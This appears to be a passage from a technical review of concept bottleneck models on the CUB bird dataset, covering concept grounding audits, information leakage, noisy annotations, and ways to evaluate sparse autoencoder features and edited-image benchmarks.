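Another possible cause was sharing one set of features across all concepts. The experiment does not support this, because giving each concept its own features increased the species information from 65% to 72% with ResNet50 and from 21% to 43% with BagNet-33. The audit's explanation is that its scoring method forces concepts to compete when they share features.

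The last possible cause was the length of the feature vector. A standard concept score is the product of two vector lengths and the cosine of the angle between the vectors, so a long feature vector can raise many concept scores at once. In a separate experiment on a weaker CBM, removing both lengths cut species accuracy from 39.8% to 3.4%, while concept accuracy fell only from 82.8% to 81.6%.

The final model, which combines local patches, separate features, scores without lengths and no species training, reaches 43% under class-level labels and 25% under instance-level labels. The workers' labels, which are instance-level, give 37.5%, so the comparable figure is 25%, which is 12 points lower. Saralajew and colleagues instead compare the 37.5% with the 43% and note that the two are close. Oddly, this model has the lowest concept accuracy of the three under instance-level labels (74.8%, against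 about 80% for the CBM and CEM) but the highest AUROC (70.2%, against 64.0% and 66.6%).

### The head stands in for the body

Every BagNet score comes from one patch, so Saralajew and colleagues could check where that patch was. They did this for concepts that were present, visible and correctly predicted, and counted a hit if the patch's centre was within about 34 pixels of the marked body part.

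| Part | Hits, class-level training | Hits, instance-level training |
|---|---|---|
| Head and bill | 80% | 59% |
| Body | 18% | 46% |
| Wing | 21% | 39% |
| Tail | 1% | 8% |
| Leg | 3% | 4% |

With class-level labels, the model predicts head concepts from the head, and largely predicts body, wing and tail concepts from there too. Either every photograph of a species is labelled "white belly" or none is, so the best patch for predicting "white belly" is the one that best identifies the species, which is often the head. Restricting the model to small patches stops it from using the whole bird, but does not make it use the patch that shows the relevant body part.

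A stricter test compares concepts with the same description on different parts, such as a black wing and a black tail. The patch was closer to the correct part 51.9% of the time with class-level training and 56.9% with instance-level training, compared with 50% by chance. Instance-level labels help, but this model still rarely relies on a bird's legs to predict their colour. The test also leaves out false positives, where a model predicts a concept that isn't there.

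### Blurring the part

The localisation test works only for models with local features. To include the CEM, the audit blurred the body part named in each concept and measured how far the concept score fell. It then repeated this with a random area and with an unrelated body part.

| Model | Drop, named part | Drop, random area | Drop, unrelated part | Species prediction changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
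| Constrained BagNet-33 | 0.437 | 0.082 | 0.284 | 29.1% |
| CEM | 0.034 | 0.017 | 0.031 | 19.4% |

(The middle two columns follow from the differences that Saralajew and colleagues report. The species column refers to blurring the named part.)

Both models were trained on class-level labels. Blurring the part that a concept names lowers the constrained model's score by 0.755 when that part is the head, but by only 0.135 for other parts. The CEM's scores hardly change, although its species prediction changes in almost a fifth of the cases. Comparing its scores before and after blurring would therefore not show why the prediction changed.

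The two rows use different scales, from −1 to 1 for the constrained model and from 0 to 1 for the CEM. A small drop in a CEM probability can also reflect a large loss of evidence. If the raw value behind the probability falls from 6 to 3, the probability falls only from 0.998 to 0.953. This could explain why all of the CEM's drops are small, but not why blurring the belly affects a belly concept only about a tenth more than blurring some other part.

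### Earlier tests of grounding

The suspicion arose soon after modern bottleneck models did. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) used saliency maps, which estimate how much each pixel influenced a score. The maps for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and those for "leg colour" missed the legs. The researchers acknowledge that such maps may be poorly suited to bottleneck models.

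Huang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *On the Concept Trustworthiness in Concept Bottleneck Models*, scored this by drawing a box around the peak of a concept's map and checking whether the marked body part was inside it. The standard CBM scored only 11.7% to 26.2%, depending on which of eight networks it used. When they erased the head from one photograph, the model's probability for "grey forehead" fell only from 86.4% to 82.7%. Their own model, which makes predictions from local features, scored between 42.4% and 70.5%. Its training used class-level labels and information about which concepts belong to the same body part, but no marked positions. A better design can therefore partly overcome the obstacle that shared labels pose to grounding.

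Masking experiments test grounding without saliency maps. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024) blacked out either the relevant body part or an unrelated one. On CUB, hiding the relevant part changed the CBM's concept scores by 0.113 on average, and hiding an unrelated part changed them by 0.107, so the model could often still predict the colour of a hidden tail. The test can detect grounding where it exists, since the corresponding changes were 0.500 and 0.052 on artificial images of squares and triangles that occurred independently of each other.

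Raman and colleagues recommend CEMs and a probabilistic variant of the CBM, partly because their scores change less under masking. On CUB, the variant's scores changed by 0.008 when the relevant part was masked and by 0.007 when an unrelated part was masked. Saralajew and colleagues interpret such numbers as insensitivity. This is the more natural reading, because a score that stays stable when an unrelated part is masked is useful only if it changes when the relevant part is masked.

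### Playing cards and X-rays

CUB can't separate the effect of shared labels from the effect of wrong ones, because its class-level labels are both. Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2024), in *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?*, removed the errors by generating pictures of three playing cards on a random background. Each concept is a particular card, the target is the hand's rank in three-card poker, and every card labelled as present is visible. They made three versions of 10,000 images each:

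- random cards, drawn freely from the full pack of 52
- poker cards, drawn so that all ranks of hand are equally common
- class-level poker cards, where each rank always consists of the same three cards, using 11 cards in total

They then measured the share of positive evidence for each concept that came from the correct card. This share was mostly 70% to 80% in the first two versions. It was 30% to 40% for an ordinary network trained without concept labels, about what an even spread of evidence over the three cards would give. In the class-level version, the share was low for most concepts.

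The two of hearts and the four of hearts appear only in the straight flush, always together, so the network can predict both from either card. The four of clubs appears in two hands with different neighbours, which makes the card itself a more useful cue, and the network did use it. Average concept accuracy was 99.99% in the class-level version and slightly lower in the other two. Perfect labels and near-perfect accuracy did not prevent the network from predicting cards from others in the hand, because nothing in the data made that shortcut produce errors.

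Furby and colleagues found a weaker version of this pattern on CheXpert. They compared models trained on the original labels with models trained on a class-level version, which used only the most common combination of three, four or five findings. The three-finding combination was lung opacity, pleural effusion and support devices. The class-level models highlighted nearly the same region for every finding, while the models trained on the original labels highlighted different regions. Even the models trained on the original labels placed less than 40% of the positive evidence inside the areas that radiologists had outlined. For lung opacity, the class-level model scored higher, probably because the region it highlighted for every finding was the right one for lung opacity.

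Inferring concepts from the class is less of a problem in CheXpert, because each X-ray has its own combination of findings and a model can't infer them all from a single class. A milder form of the shortcut remains, since a model can infer one finding from another when the two often occur together, as a pneumothorax and a chest tube do.

### The defence of leakage

Poor grounding (reliance on the wrong pixels) and leakage often occur together, but they are separate problems. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) proposed two measures of leakage. Concepts-task leakage is the extra information that a predicted concept carries about the target, compared with the concept's true value. Interconcept leakage is the extra information that predicted concepts carry about each other.

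Leakage doesn't require class-level labels. Margeloiu and colleagues trained models on knee X-rays with only one concept at a time. Predicting the arthritis grade from that concept's true value gave a typical error of 0.59 to 0.80. Predicting it from the joint model's single concept score gave errors of 0.44 to 0.50, so the score must have contained information beyond the concept.

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* argues that leakage, which most researchers treat as a defect, is often necessary. Real concept sets are usually incomplete, and a model that uses only the information in an incomplete set cannot be accurate. On the 22-concept version of CUB, an independently trained CBM, which leaks very little, identified 47.6% of the birds. A hybrid model with 500 additional unlabelled values identified 73.3%, with almost the same average concept AUROC (93.7%, against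 93.9% for the CBM).

Under the paper's definition, leakage is benign if it meets two conditions. X is the image, Y is the target, C is the true concepts and R is the additional information. For concept i, $\bar{C}_i$ is the part of the representation that an intervention replaces, and $\hat{C}_{-i}$ is everything the model holds about the other concepts.

$$\text{Sufficiency:} \quad I(Y; R \mid C) \approx I(Y; X \mid C)$$

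$$\text{Localisation:} \quad I(Y; \bar{C}_i \mid R_i, \hat{C}_{-i}) \approx I(Y; C_i \mid C_{-i})$$

Sufficiency means that R holds all the information in the image that helps predict the target and is missing from the concepts. Localisation means that a concept contributes to the prediction only through the part that a person can correct. To encourage both, the paper penalises wrong predictions made after all concepts have been set to their labels. With this penalty, several models that had stopped responding to corrections on the 22-concept set responded to them again.

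To examine how the hybrid model uses its concepts, the paper also listed the five inputs with the largest weights for each species. On average, 4.3 of the five matched those of the independent CBM, although the hybrid had 522 inputs. Two independent CBMs with different random seeds shared 4.5, while a hybrid trained without the penalty shared only 2.0 with the independent CBM.

This is good evidence that the species classifier f gives the named concepts their usual weight, but much weaker evidence that those concepts describe the photograph. The AUROC, the corrections and the weights all come from class-level labels, so a model that predicts the species and then looks up its concepts would do well on all three. The defence addresses the objection that leaky models ignore their concepts, but the audit's more serious objection is that the concepts themselves may be derived from a species prediction.

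The two papers also define an incomplete concept set differently. The defence treats the full set of 112 concepts as complete because each species has its own combination. Saralajew and colleagues call the same set incomplete because the workers' labels for a photograph usually don't identify the bird. Both are right about the labels they use. But a model can only use what is in the photograph, so the second definition is the relevant one for deciding whether it needs extra information.

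### Useful and misleading leakage

The positions are closer than the titles suggest. Saralajew and colleagues agree that some leakage can be necessary and don't want to remove every source of extra accuracy. They ask only that researchers identify the source before attributing the extra accuracy to the concepts. They also concede that they studied one dataset and did not test interventions. They tested only whether the scores depend on the evidence a person would inspect.

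*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* concedes that leakage can make a model almost unresponsive to corrections, that shortcuts are a legitimate safety concern, and that concepts from an incomplete set can only partly explain a prediction. It also grants that benign leakage alone doesn't guarantee useful corrections, since their usefulness also depends on f. Verghese and colleagues' proof that corrections can be harmful concerns this kind of leakage.

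A leakage score alone isn't enough to tell which kind a model has. When Skirzyński and colleagues calculated both of Parisini's measures for four models, the lowest scores by far, 0.002 and 0.000, came from a model that predicts the target from the image and not from its concepts. Its scores were low because its prediction didn't depend on the concepts. The CBM scored 0.052 and 0.012, and the CEM 0.098 and 0.024.

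Several measurements together would tell more:

| Measurement | Useful leakage | Misleading leakage |
|---|---|---|
| Species probes on the scores and on the full bottleneck | The extra information is in a separate, declared part | The scores reveal more about the species than the concepts do |
| Blurring the named part | Its concept score falls, and more than for other parts | The score stays put, or falls equally for any part |
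| Concept AUROC among photographs of one species | Well above 0.5 | About 0.5 |
| Correcting a few concepts to match the photograph | The prediction improves or stays the same | The prediction gets worse |

Saralajew and colleagues recommend the first two checks, among others. The third would test directly for the lookup shortcut by measuring whether, across all photographs of black terns, the model gives "white underparts" a higher score for the birds that have them. A model that only recognises the species gives every black tern the same score, so its AUROC is 0.5, however high its accuracy on the whole dataset. One worker's label per photograph is too noisy for this test, because labelling errors would also pull a well-grounded model's AUROC towards 0.5. Several people would have to relabel a sample, perhaps limited to photographs that clearly show the relevant parts, as in the sparrow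 study in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*.

Those new labels would also make the fourth measurement more realistic, because interventions on CUB normally insert the species' official labels, even when a black tern looks unusual for its species.

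## Uncertain and mistaken annotations

CUB annotators rated how sure they were of each answer, but the standard labels are binary, so in a benchmark a guess about a half-hidden tail counts as much as a clear view of it. Some researchers convert the certainty scores into probabilities. Others assume that some of the labels are wrong and train models to tolerate the errors. Both approaches depend on what kinds of mistakes annotators make.

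### Putting a number on "probably"

The certainty ratings have no agreed numerical values, so researchers have to choose them. *Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization* (Penaloza, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses the ratings to add errors, flipping 10% of the labels rated "definitely", 20% of those rated "probably", and so on down the scale. The table compares the PyTorch Concepts values described earlier with the chance that a label is not flipped.

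| Score | PyTorch Concepts | Penaloza and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Definitely | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Probably | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Guessing | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Not visible | 0.50 | 0.60 |

In figures from the audit by Saralajew and colleagues, labels rated "definitely" match the species vote 84% of the time, and the remaining labels match it about 80% of the time. This is only a rough check, because the vote can be wrong and "absent" labels match it easily, but the four-point gap suggests that the scores separate good labels from bad ones less sharply than assumed in either column.

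### One wing colour, three sets of numbers

Workers gave one certainty score for each attribute group. Suppose a worker chose "grey" for wing colour and rated the answer "probably", which a researcher converts to 0.7. The researcher must then assign values to the other colours. Collins and colleagues distinguish two readings of the score. On the broad reading, the worker doubted every option, so each unchosen colour gets 1 − 0.7 = 0.3. On the narrow reading, the worker hesitated between a few options, perhaps grey and brown, and had ruled out the rest. CUB doesn't record which other options the worker was considering, so under this reading a program using the original data could at best lower the value for "grey" and leave the others at 0.

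| Wing colour | Broad | Narrow, brown known | Narrow, second option unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grey | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Brown | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Black | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| White | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Yellow | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Buff | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 2.2 | 1.0 | 0.7 |

Under the broad reading, the bird has 2.2 wing colours, although the worker named only one. The default table in PyTorch Concepts is worse. Without the flip, all six colours would get 0.75, so the worker's choice of grey would make no difference.

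The predicted species can depend on both the reading and the number assigned to "probably". Suppose, with invented weights, that a linear classifier scores a grey-winged species at four times the "grey" value, and a species with black, white and buff wings at twice the sum of those three values. On the broad reading, the grey-winged species leads by 2.8 to 1.8 if "probably" means 0.7, ties at 2.4 if it means 0.6, and trails by 2.0 to 3.0 if it means 0.5. If only the "grey" value is softened, the grey-winged species scores higher in all three cases.

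Collins and colleagues found that both choices matter. They used softened labels to correct a concept embedding model's bird concepts, either in random order or in an order set by a policy called Skyline. Skyline is given the true species and the person's answers in advance and picks the most helpful correction at each step, so its results are an approximate upper limit. The number chosen for "probably" affected species accuracy, sometimes dramatically, and the broad reading could substantially reduce the benefit of corrections. Collins and colleagues think the broad reading makes annotators look less confident than they were.

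Averaging the softened labels over all photographs of a species raised accuracy markedly. Averaging removes some individual mistakes but also gives the classifier a description of a typical bird of the species, so the gain does not show that the averages describe each photograph better. Training on the averages also helped the model handle less certain answers from individual workers.

### CUB-S

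In the same 2023 study, Collins and colleagues collected probabilities directly from 89 participants recruited through the crowdsourcing site Prolific. Each participant annotated all 28 attribute groups for two test photographs, producing the 4,984 group annotations in CUB-S. Participants ticked every option they found plausible and dragged a bar to give each one a value between 0 and 100. In the data repository, *cub s*, Collins, Barker and Espinosa Zarlenga count every unticked option as 0.

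The photographs are harder than average. About half were misclassified by all the bottleneck and embedding models from four training runs, so accuracy on CUB-S is not comparable with accuracy on the full test set.

An annotator is well calibrated if the options they rate at 70% are right 70% of the time. Most participants were reasonably calibrated and a few very poorly, but the many correct zeros for rare options such as purple make calibration look better than it was. Participants tended to set small probabilities too low and large ones too high. Their most common values were 0 and 100, with another peak at 50, where the bar started.

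The calibration test is also flawed because Collins and colleagues took the "correct" answers from the original CUB annotations, averaged over each species, and they caution that these are not definitive. A participant who accurately described an unusual bird would count as miscalibrated. Participants also gave substantial probability to attributes outside the standard 112, so the ten-species filter removes attributes that people report seeing.

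When the embedding models were given these answers, Skyline's first corrections raised species accuracy quickly, but its last ones, which often included upperparts colour, lowered it. Training on softened labels recovered part of the loss. A drop in accuracy does not prove that the participant was wrong, because a truthful correction can also lead the classifier to the wrong species, as with the black tern.

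The noise experiments of 2025 and 2026 discussed below add errors to existing labels at a known rate rather than using CUB-S. This makes the damage easy to measure but not necessarily realistic.

### Labels flipped at random

Park, Mun and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, flipped each of the 112 concept labels independently with a fixed probability and trained models on the altered labels. The last column gives the independent model's species accuracy after every concept has been corrected. All values are percentages.

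| Labels flipped | Concepts, independent | Species, independent | Concepts, joint | Species, joint | Species, all corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96.5 | 74.3 | 92.4 | – | 99.8 |
| 10 | 93.8 | 57.7 | 85.9 | 75.2 | 98.4 |
| 20 | 91.6 | 50.3 | 78.4 | 69.2 | 95.7 |
| 30 | 89.1 | 23.3 | 67.6 | 59.8 | 89.4 |
| 40 | 85.4 | 4.0 | 57.3 | 50.1 | 53.1 |

In the independent model, flipping 10% of the concept labels lowers concept accuracy by under three points but species accuracy by almost 17. Correcting every predicted concept still brings species accuracy to 98.4%, so most of the loss at this level comes from errors in the concept scores. With 40% of labels flipped, the species classifier is also less accurate, reaching only 53.1% even when given perfect concepts.

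The joint model keeps much more of its species accuracy but predicts the concepts poorly. With 40% of labels flipped, it still identifies half of the birds, but its concept accuracy is 57.3%, far below the roughly 80% that a model would score by always answering "absent". Its concept scores must therefore contain species information that no longer matches the concept names (leakage). Its concept accuracy also stays just below the share of unflipped labels (90%, 80%, 70% and 60%), as expected if the network had memorised many of the flips.

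The losses were smaller on AwA2, a collection of 37,322 photographs of 50 kinds of animal with 85 attributes. With 30% of labels flipped, the independent model's accuracy in identifying the animal fell from 86.5% to 77.1%. Adding errors to the target labels reduced performance only slightly on either dataset.

Even uniform flips affect some concepts far more than others. Park and colleagues call a concept susceptible if its accuracy falls by more than the average, and about 23% of the 112 concepts are. At 40% flips, accuracy was 39.6% on the susceptible concepts and 98.6% on the rest. They suspect that the susceptible concepts are more ambiguous, but a simpler explanation is that the model answers "absent" more often as flips increase. If about a fifth of a species' labels are "present", as estimated earlier, this would sharply reduce accuracy on roughly that share of concepts and barely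 change it on the others. Recall for each concept would settle the question. The paper's examples can't be used to settle it, because they include concepts, such as "orange upper tail", that are not among the 112.

A larger problem is that these flips come after the species vote, whereas workers made their mistakes before it. As calculated earlier, a vote over 24 photographs removes almost all errors if they are independent and occur at a rate of 20%. At 40%, a clear majority would still restore about four labels in five. Independent flips therefore imitate errors that the standard CUB procedure already removes, rather than the shared errors that remain after the vote.

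### Errors shared by a whole species

In a smaller experiment that comes closer to such shared errors, Park and colleagues had ChatGPT assign CUB attributes to each species and trained a model on those labels. The labels matched the standard ones only 21.8% of the time, yet the model identified 68.5% of the birds, compared with 74.3% for a model trained on the standard labels. Flipping 10% of labels at random had lowered accuracy by almost three times as much.

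(The 21.8% is probably an overlap between the attributes marked "present". A list containing nothing but "absent" would match about 80% of all labels.)

Species-wide errors can leave a benchmark score almost unchanged, even though random flips lower it. This makes sense because, as with the species vote, a label shared by a whole species helps to identify that species even when the label is wrong.

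Fenoglio and colleagues created an extreme case on ASIA, a small synthetic benchmark with yes-or-no variables, by flipping 60% of the concept labels in training. A concept embedding model's concept accuracy fell from 91.0% to 16.1%, while its target accuracy stayed at 81.3%. The model had evidently learned the opposite of most concepts, and an inverted concept is just as useful for predicting the target.

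Annotators can also disagree about what a concept means, as when two hospitals use different thresholds for an enlarged heart. Fenoglio and colleagues simulated this by swapping labels for selected concepts at selected institutions, using ASIA and a set of chest X-rays. Accuracy hardly changed when they selected 30% of the concepts and 30% of the institutions. At 60% of each, accuracy fell as they swapped more labels, especially on ASIA.

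### Errors that follow visibility

The certainty-based flips of Penaloza and colleagues come closest to imitating errors caused by poor visibility, because they change labels for hidden parts four times as often as labels for parts the worker was sure about. These flips lowered the species accuracy of a jointly trained bottleneck model from 75.3% to 73.3%, and its concept AUROC from 0.937 to 0.876. Both measures fell more for a concept embedding model, with accuracy dropping from 80.0% to 70.4% and AUROC from 0.946 to 0.831.

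The imitation is only partial, because the flips go in both directions and are independent from photograph to photograph, whereas a species vote consistently marks a hidden black wing as "present". Training also adds visibility errors, since random cropping can cut the tail out of a photograph without changing its tail labels.

Leaving doubtful labels out may be safer than guessing them. Fenoglio and colleagues compared hidden and flipped labels on ASIA and ALARM, another synthetic benchmark. Hiding 30% of the concept labels lowered concept accuracy by at most 0.2 points, while flipping 30% lowered it by between 1.1 and 2.4 points. However, with hidden labels, the embedding model's target accuracy on ALARM fell by 7.6 points and varied widely between runs. For CUB, the equivalent would be to skip "not visible" labels in the training loss, but neither benchmark contains photographs, so the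 results may not carry over.

### Training against wrong labels

Park and colleagues recommend sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM). Before each update, SAM moves the model's weights a short distance in the direction that increases the loss fastest. It computes the gradient at that point and uses it to update the original weights. This favours solutions in which small changes to the weights barely affect the loss.

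On CUB, SAM raised the independent model's species accuracy by 4.7 points with clean labels, 3.9 points with 20% flipped and 1.0 point with 40% flipped. These results suggest that SAM improves the model generally rather than making it especially resistant to noise. Two other image networks provide stronger evidence of noise resistance. With 20% of labels flipped, SAM added 11.4 points for ResNet-18 and 16.2 for a vision transformer, compared with 4.2 for each on clean labels. With 40% flipped, no network exceeded 5% accuracy, with or without SAM.

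With 20% of labels flipped and no SAM, correcting the five concepts with the most uncertain scores raised species accuracy from 50.3% to 71.2%, while correcting five random concepts raised it to only 56.2%. The corrections always used the clean labels, so a real annotator, who would make some mistakes, would achieve smaller gains.

Penaloza and colleagues changed the loss instead. Their method, Concept Preference Optimization (CPO), adapts a technique for training language models on preferences. For each concept, CPO randomly picks "present" or "absent" according to the model's current score, and updates the model towards the recorded label only if the pick differs from that label. If the model gives the recorded label probability π, the average update size is (1 − π)², compared with 1 − π under the ordinary loss.

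| Probability of the recorded label | Ordinary update | CPO update |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.90 |

Wrong labels provably distort CPO's updates less than those of the ordinary loss, but only in absolute terms, because all of CPO's updates are smaller. When a confident model is trained on a wrong label (the last row), CPO reduces the update by only 5%, whereas it reduces the update from an easy correct label by 90%. Such errors therefore gain influence relative to correct labels. If a fifth of the labels are wrong on photographs that all look alike, the score for the true value settles at 0.80 under the ordinary loss and 0.67 under CPO. Both scores are above 0.5, and so correct, but CPO's is less certain. The proof therefore doesn't explain the measured gains, which may come from slower memorisation of individual mistakes.

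CPO raised the bottleneck model's species accuracy from 75.3% to 80.0% on the standard labels and from 73.3% to 79.3% with certainty-based flips, so most of its advantage was present without added noise. It protected concept predictions less well than species accuracy. When Penaloza and colleagues altered 40% of the attribute groups by swapping labels between related options, such as brown and red wings, the CPO model still identified 78.0% of the birds, but its concept AUROC fell from 0.952 to 0.695.

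## Scoring unsupervised features and testing with edited images

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns its features without concept labels, but researchers can use CUB's labels afterwards to check whether any feature corresponds to a concept such as "striped belly". A good match shows only that the feature and the concept occur in the same photographs, which could also be true of a feature that responds to sparrows. Researchers can distinguish a belly feature from a sparrow feature by testing it on photographs edited to change only the belly.

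### One feature for each attribute

Klotz and colleagues ran CUB photographs through a trained image network, either CLIP or DINOv2, and trained SAEs on its output. They then reduced each feature's activation to 1 if it was above zero and 0 otherwise. This gives every feature a column of zeros and ones, one per photograph, in the same format as the labels for an attribute. With $z_l$ for the column of feature l and $y_a$ for the labels of attribute a, the matching feature is the one with the highest F1:

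$$l_a^* = \arg\max_l F_1(y_a, z_l).$$

The SAE's score is the average of these best F1 values over the attributes.

Klotz and colleagues deliberately round each activation to zero or one, discarding its strength, to penalise a feature that is weakly active for one concept and strongly active for another. They also tried a matching method that uses the strengths. On CUB, it barely beat an untrained SAE, and its single-feature version did worse than the untrained SAE.

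A single feature may be too narrow to match a label, because SAEs often split a concept across several features. One feature might respond to the striped bellies of sparrows and another to those of woodpeckers, so each would miss about half of the photographs labelled "striped belly".

### The greedy procedure on eight images

For split concepts, Klotz and colleagues developed Fully-Binary Matching Pursuit (FBMP), which matches an attribute to a small group of features. The group counts as active on a photograph if at least one of its features is. FBMP adds one feature at a time, choosing by a variant of F1 that can favour precision P over recall R:

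$$F_\beta = \frac{(1+\beta^2)PR}{\beta^2 P + R}.$$

The recommended setting is β = 0.5, which favours precision, because later features can cover photographs that an early feature missed but cannot remove its false positives.

The table shows an invented example with eight photographs, four of them labelled "striped belly".

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | F1 | F0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
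| Label | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – | – |
| Feature A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| Feature B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| Feature C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.57 | 0.63 |

Matching with a single feature picks A, with an F1 of 0.80. FBMP proceeds as follows:

1. B has the highest F0.5, so it joins the group. The group's F1 is 0.67.
2. FBMP removes photographs 1 and 2 from the label, since B covers them. Only 3 and 4 are left.
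3. Against these two, C has an F0.5 of 0.71, A has 0.38 and B has 0. FBMP tries C.
4. B and C together are active on photographs 1, 2, 3, 4 and 7. F1 rises to 0.89, so C stays.
5. No labelled photograph is left to cover. Another feature cannot raise F1, so FBMP stops.

If FBMP had selected features by plain F1, it would have started with A and stopped at an F1 of 0.80, because adding more features could not remove A's two false positives.

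The paper's formula for the final score joins the features with "and", which is almost certainly a misprint, since the algorithm uses "or". B and C are never active on the same photograph, so "and" would give them a score of zero.

FBMP joins features with "or", so it can combine subtypes of a concept but not its components. In the paper's example of a split concept, one feature responds to stripes and another to the belly region. A group that is active for "stripes or belly" would be active on most bird photographs. Similarly, an SAE that represented colours and body parts separately would score poorly on "yellow crown".

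FBMP, using up to three features per attribute, scored higher than single features for every kind of SAE tested. When Klotz and colleagues allowed up to 20 features, half of the attributes needed five or fewer.

### Subtracting the score of an untrained SAE

A larger SAE has more candidates for each attribute, so its best match improves by luck alone. Suppose every feature has a 50% chance of being active on each of the eight photographs. Any one feature then has a 1 in 256 chance of matching the label exactly. The chance that at least one does is 39% with 128 features and almost 100% with 4,096. With thousands of photographs, an exact match by luck is practically impossible, but the best of 4,096 random features will still tend to score higher than the best of 128.

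Klotz and colleagues therefore subtract the score that an untrained SAE gets with the same matching method. This baseline is stricter than coin flips because the untrained SAE's input comes from a trained network that already places similar birds close together. The subtraction removes the part of the score that comes from luck or from whatever random weights can extract from that input. In all their tests, the untrained score rose steadily as the number of features grew from 128 to 4,096.

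After the subtraction, larger SAEs did not always score higher. On CUB with CLIP, the score peaked at 256 features for one kind of SAE, 512 for another and 2,048 for a third, while a fourth was still improving at 4,096. All four scored well below linear classifiers trained on the labels, so the network's output contains attribute information that the SAEs do not isolate in single features or small groups.

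The same comparison showed problems with three existing measures of SAE quality. One barely distinguished trained SAEs from untrained ones, another did not distinguish them on CUB, and the third scored untrained SAEs higher.

### Features and attributes without a match

A match is evidence that a feature represents something close to the concept, but a missing match is much weaker evidence against a feature, because the feature may represent something nobody annotated. CUB's attributes describe only the bird, so a feature for branches or open water would match no label. Klotz and colleagues suspect that some unmatched features capture backgrounds or simple visual properties.

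Most features in a large SAE must go unmatched. With three features per attribute, 312 attributes can match at most 936 of 4,096 features, leaving at least 3,160 unmatched. These do not lower the SAE's score, because the score averages over attributes rather than features.

A poor score on an attribute can also have several causes. For "orange upperparts", three of the four photographs that most strongly activated the matched features lacked the label. The birds in them had orange underparts, so the features had captured the colour but not its position. For "striped breast", the photographs appeared to show the attribute, but some of the labels were wrong. For "purple underparts", none of the four photographs showed the attribute, probably because too few birds in CUB have it.

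On CheXpert, a feature that detected every enlarged heart would also score poorly, because many reports leave the finding out.

### A trained bottleneck model as the reference

Rocchi, Fel and Franchi (2025), in *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones*, compare SAEs with a trained concept bottleneck model (CBM) instead of with the labels. An SAE reconstructs each activation as a weighted sum of feature directions, with weights that are zero or positive. The vectors it can build this way form a cone. A CBM also has a direction for each concept, which it uses to compute the concept's score. The researchers ask whether the CBM's directions lie inside the SAE's cone.

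For each CBM direction $v_i$, they look for a combination of a few SAE directions, the rows of D, that comes close to it:

$$\alpha_i^* = \arg\min_{\alpha \ge 0} \|v_i - \alpha^\top D\|^2 + \lambda\|\alpha\|_1.$$

Coverage is the summed squared length of these approximations, divided by that of the original directions. It can be perfect even if no single feature matches a concept. Two SAE directions at 30 degrees on either side of $v_i$ add up to it exactly, though neither points the same way. For this reason, Rocchi and colleagues also measure the following:

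- how closely individual SAE and CBM directions correlate, and how closely their activations do
- how well a linear formula predicts the CBM's scores from the SAE's activations (R²)
- whether the 20 most active concepts in each model agree on a given image (F1)

They compared trained and untrained SAEs here too. For one standard network on CUB, the results were:

| Measure | Trained SAE | Untrained SAE |
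|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 0.25 | 0.65 |
| R² | 0.96 | 0.85 |
| F1 of the 20 most active concepts | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| Average correlation | 0.08 | 0.06 |

The untrained SAE scores much higher than the trained one on coverage. Rocchi and colleagues attribute this to its lack of learned structure, because random directions spread out and their cone covers more of the space. They conclude that the measures should only be used together. Even together, the measures separate the two SAEs less clearly on CUB than on ImageNet, where R² for the same network was 0.71 with training and 0.32 without. The trained SAE's R² of 0.96 on CUB is less impressive given that the untrained SAE reached 0.85.

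A CBM reference lets researchers compare directions inside a network, which labels alone do not. But the SAE then also scores higher when it shares the CBM's mistakes. If the CBM uses the lookup shortcut and raises its "white belly" score whenever it recognises the species, an SAE feature for that species will appear to match "white belly". Rocchi and colleagues reached similar conclusions with other kinds of CBM, but models trained on the same species-wide labels could all have the same flaw. Rocchi and colleagues call the CBM a partial reference and not a ground truth, since its concepts reflect human choices and limited annotation.

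### SUB: familiar birds with one unfamiliar attribute

*SUB* (Bader, Girrbach and colleagues, 2025) separates a concept from the things that usually accompany it by generating images of CUB species with one attribute replaced. Neither labels nor a trained CBM can make this separation. In the paper's opening example, a CBM given an image of a blue jay with a yellow crown predicts exactly the concepts of an ordinary blue jay, including the blue crown.

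An image generator asked for a blue jay with a yellow crown tends to draw an ordinary blue jay. Bader and colleagues therefore generate two images in parallel from the same random noise, one of that bird and one of any bird with a yellow crown. At each step, they average the generator's predictions for the two images where the predictions are similar and leave them unchanged where they differ. They weaken this link as the images take shape and discard the second image at the end.

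They selected the species, attributes and images in four steps:

1. They generated 20 images of each of the 200 CUB species. They kept the 33 species for which a classifier trained on CUB named all 20 correctly.
2. A model that answers questions about images identified attributes in real CUB photographs. They kept the 45 attributes on which it was at least 90% accurate.
3. They generated 500 images for each of the 1,485 combinations of species and attribute. The same model discarded images in which it did not find the new attribute, and they kept the 50 on which it was most confident. Only 831 combinations had enough images left.
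4. Four volunteers checked 40 images per attribute. Bader and colleagues dropped attributes that were correct in less than 90% of the images, along with individual combinations that had other problems.

SUB contains 38,400 images, 50 for each of 768 combinations. The 45 attributes often quoted for it were candidates, and only 32 remain in the final set, which excludes the yellow crown. Of these 32, 17 are among the standard 112 concepts, so the CBM results are based on 14 colours and three patterns.

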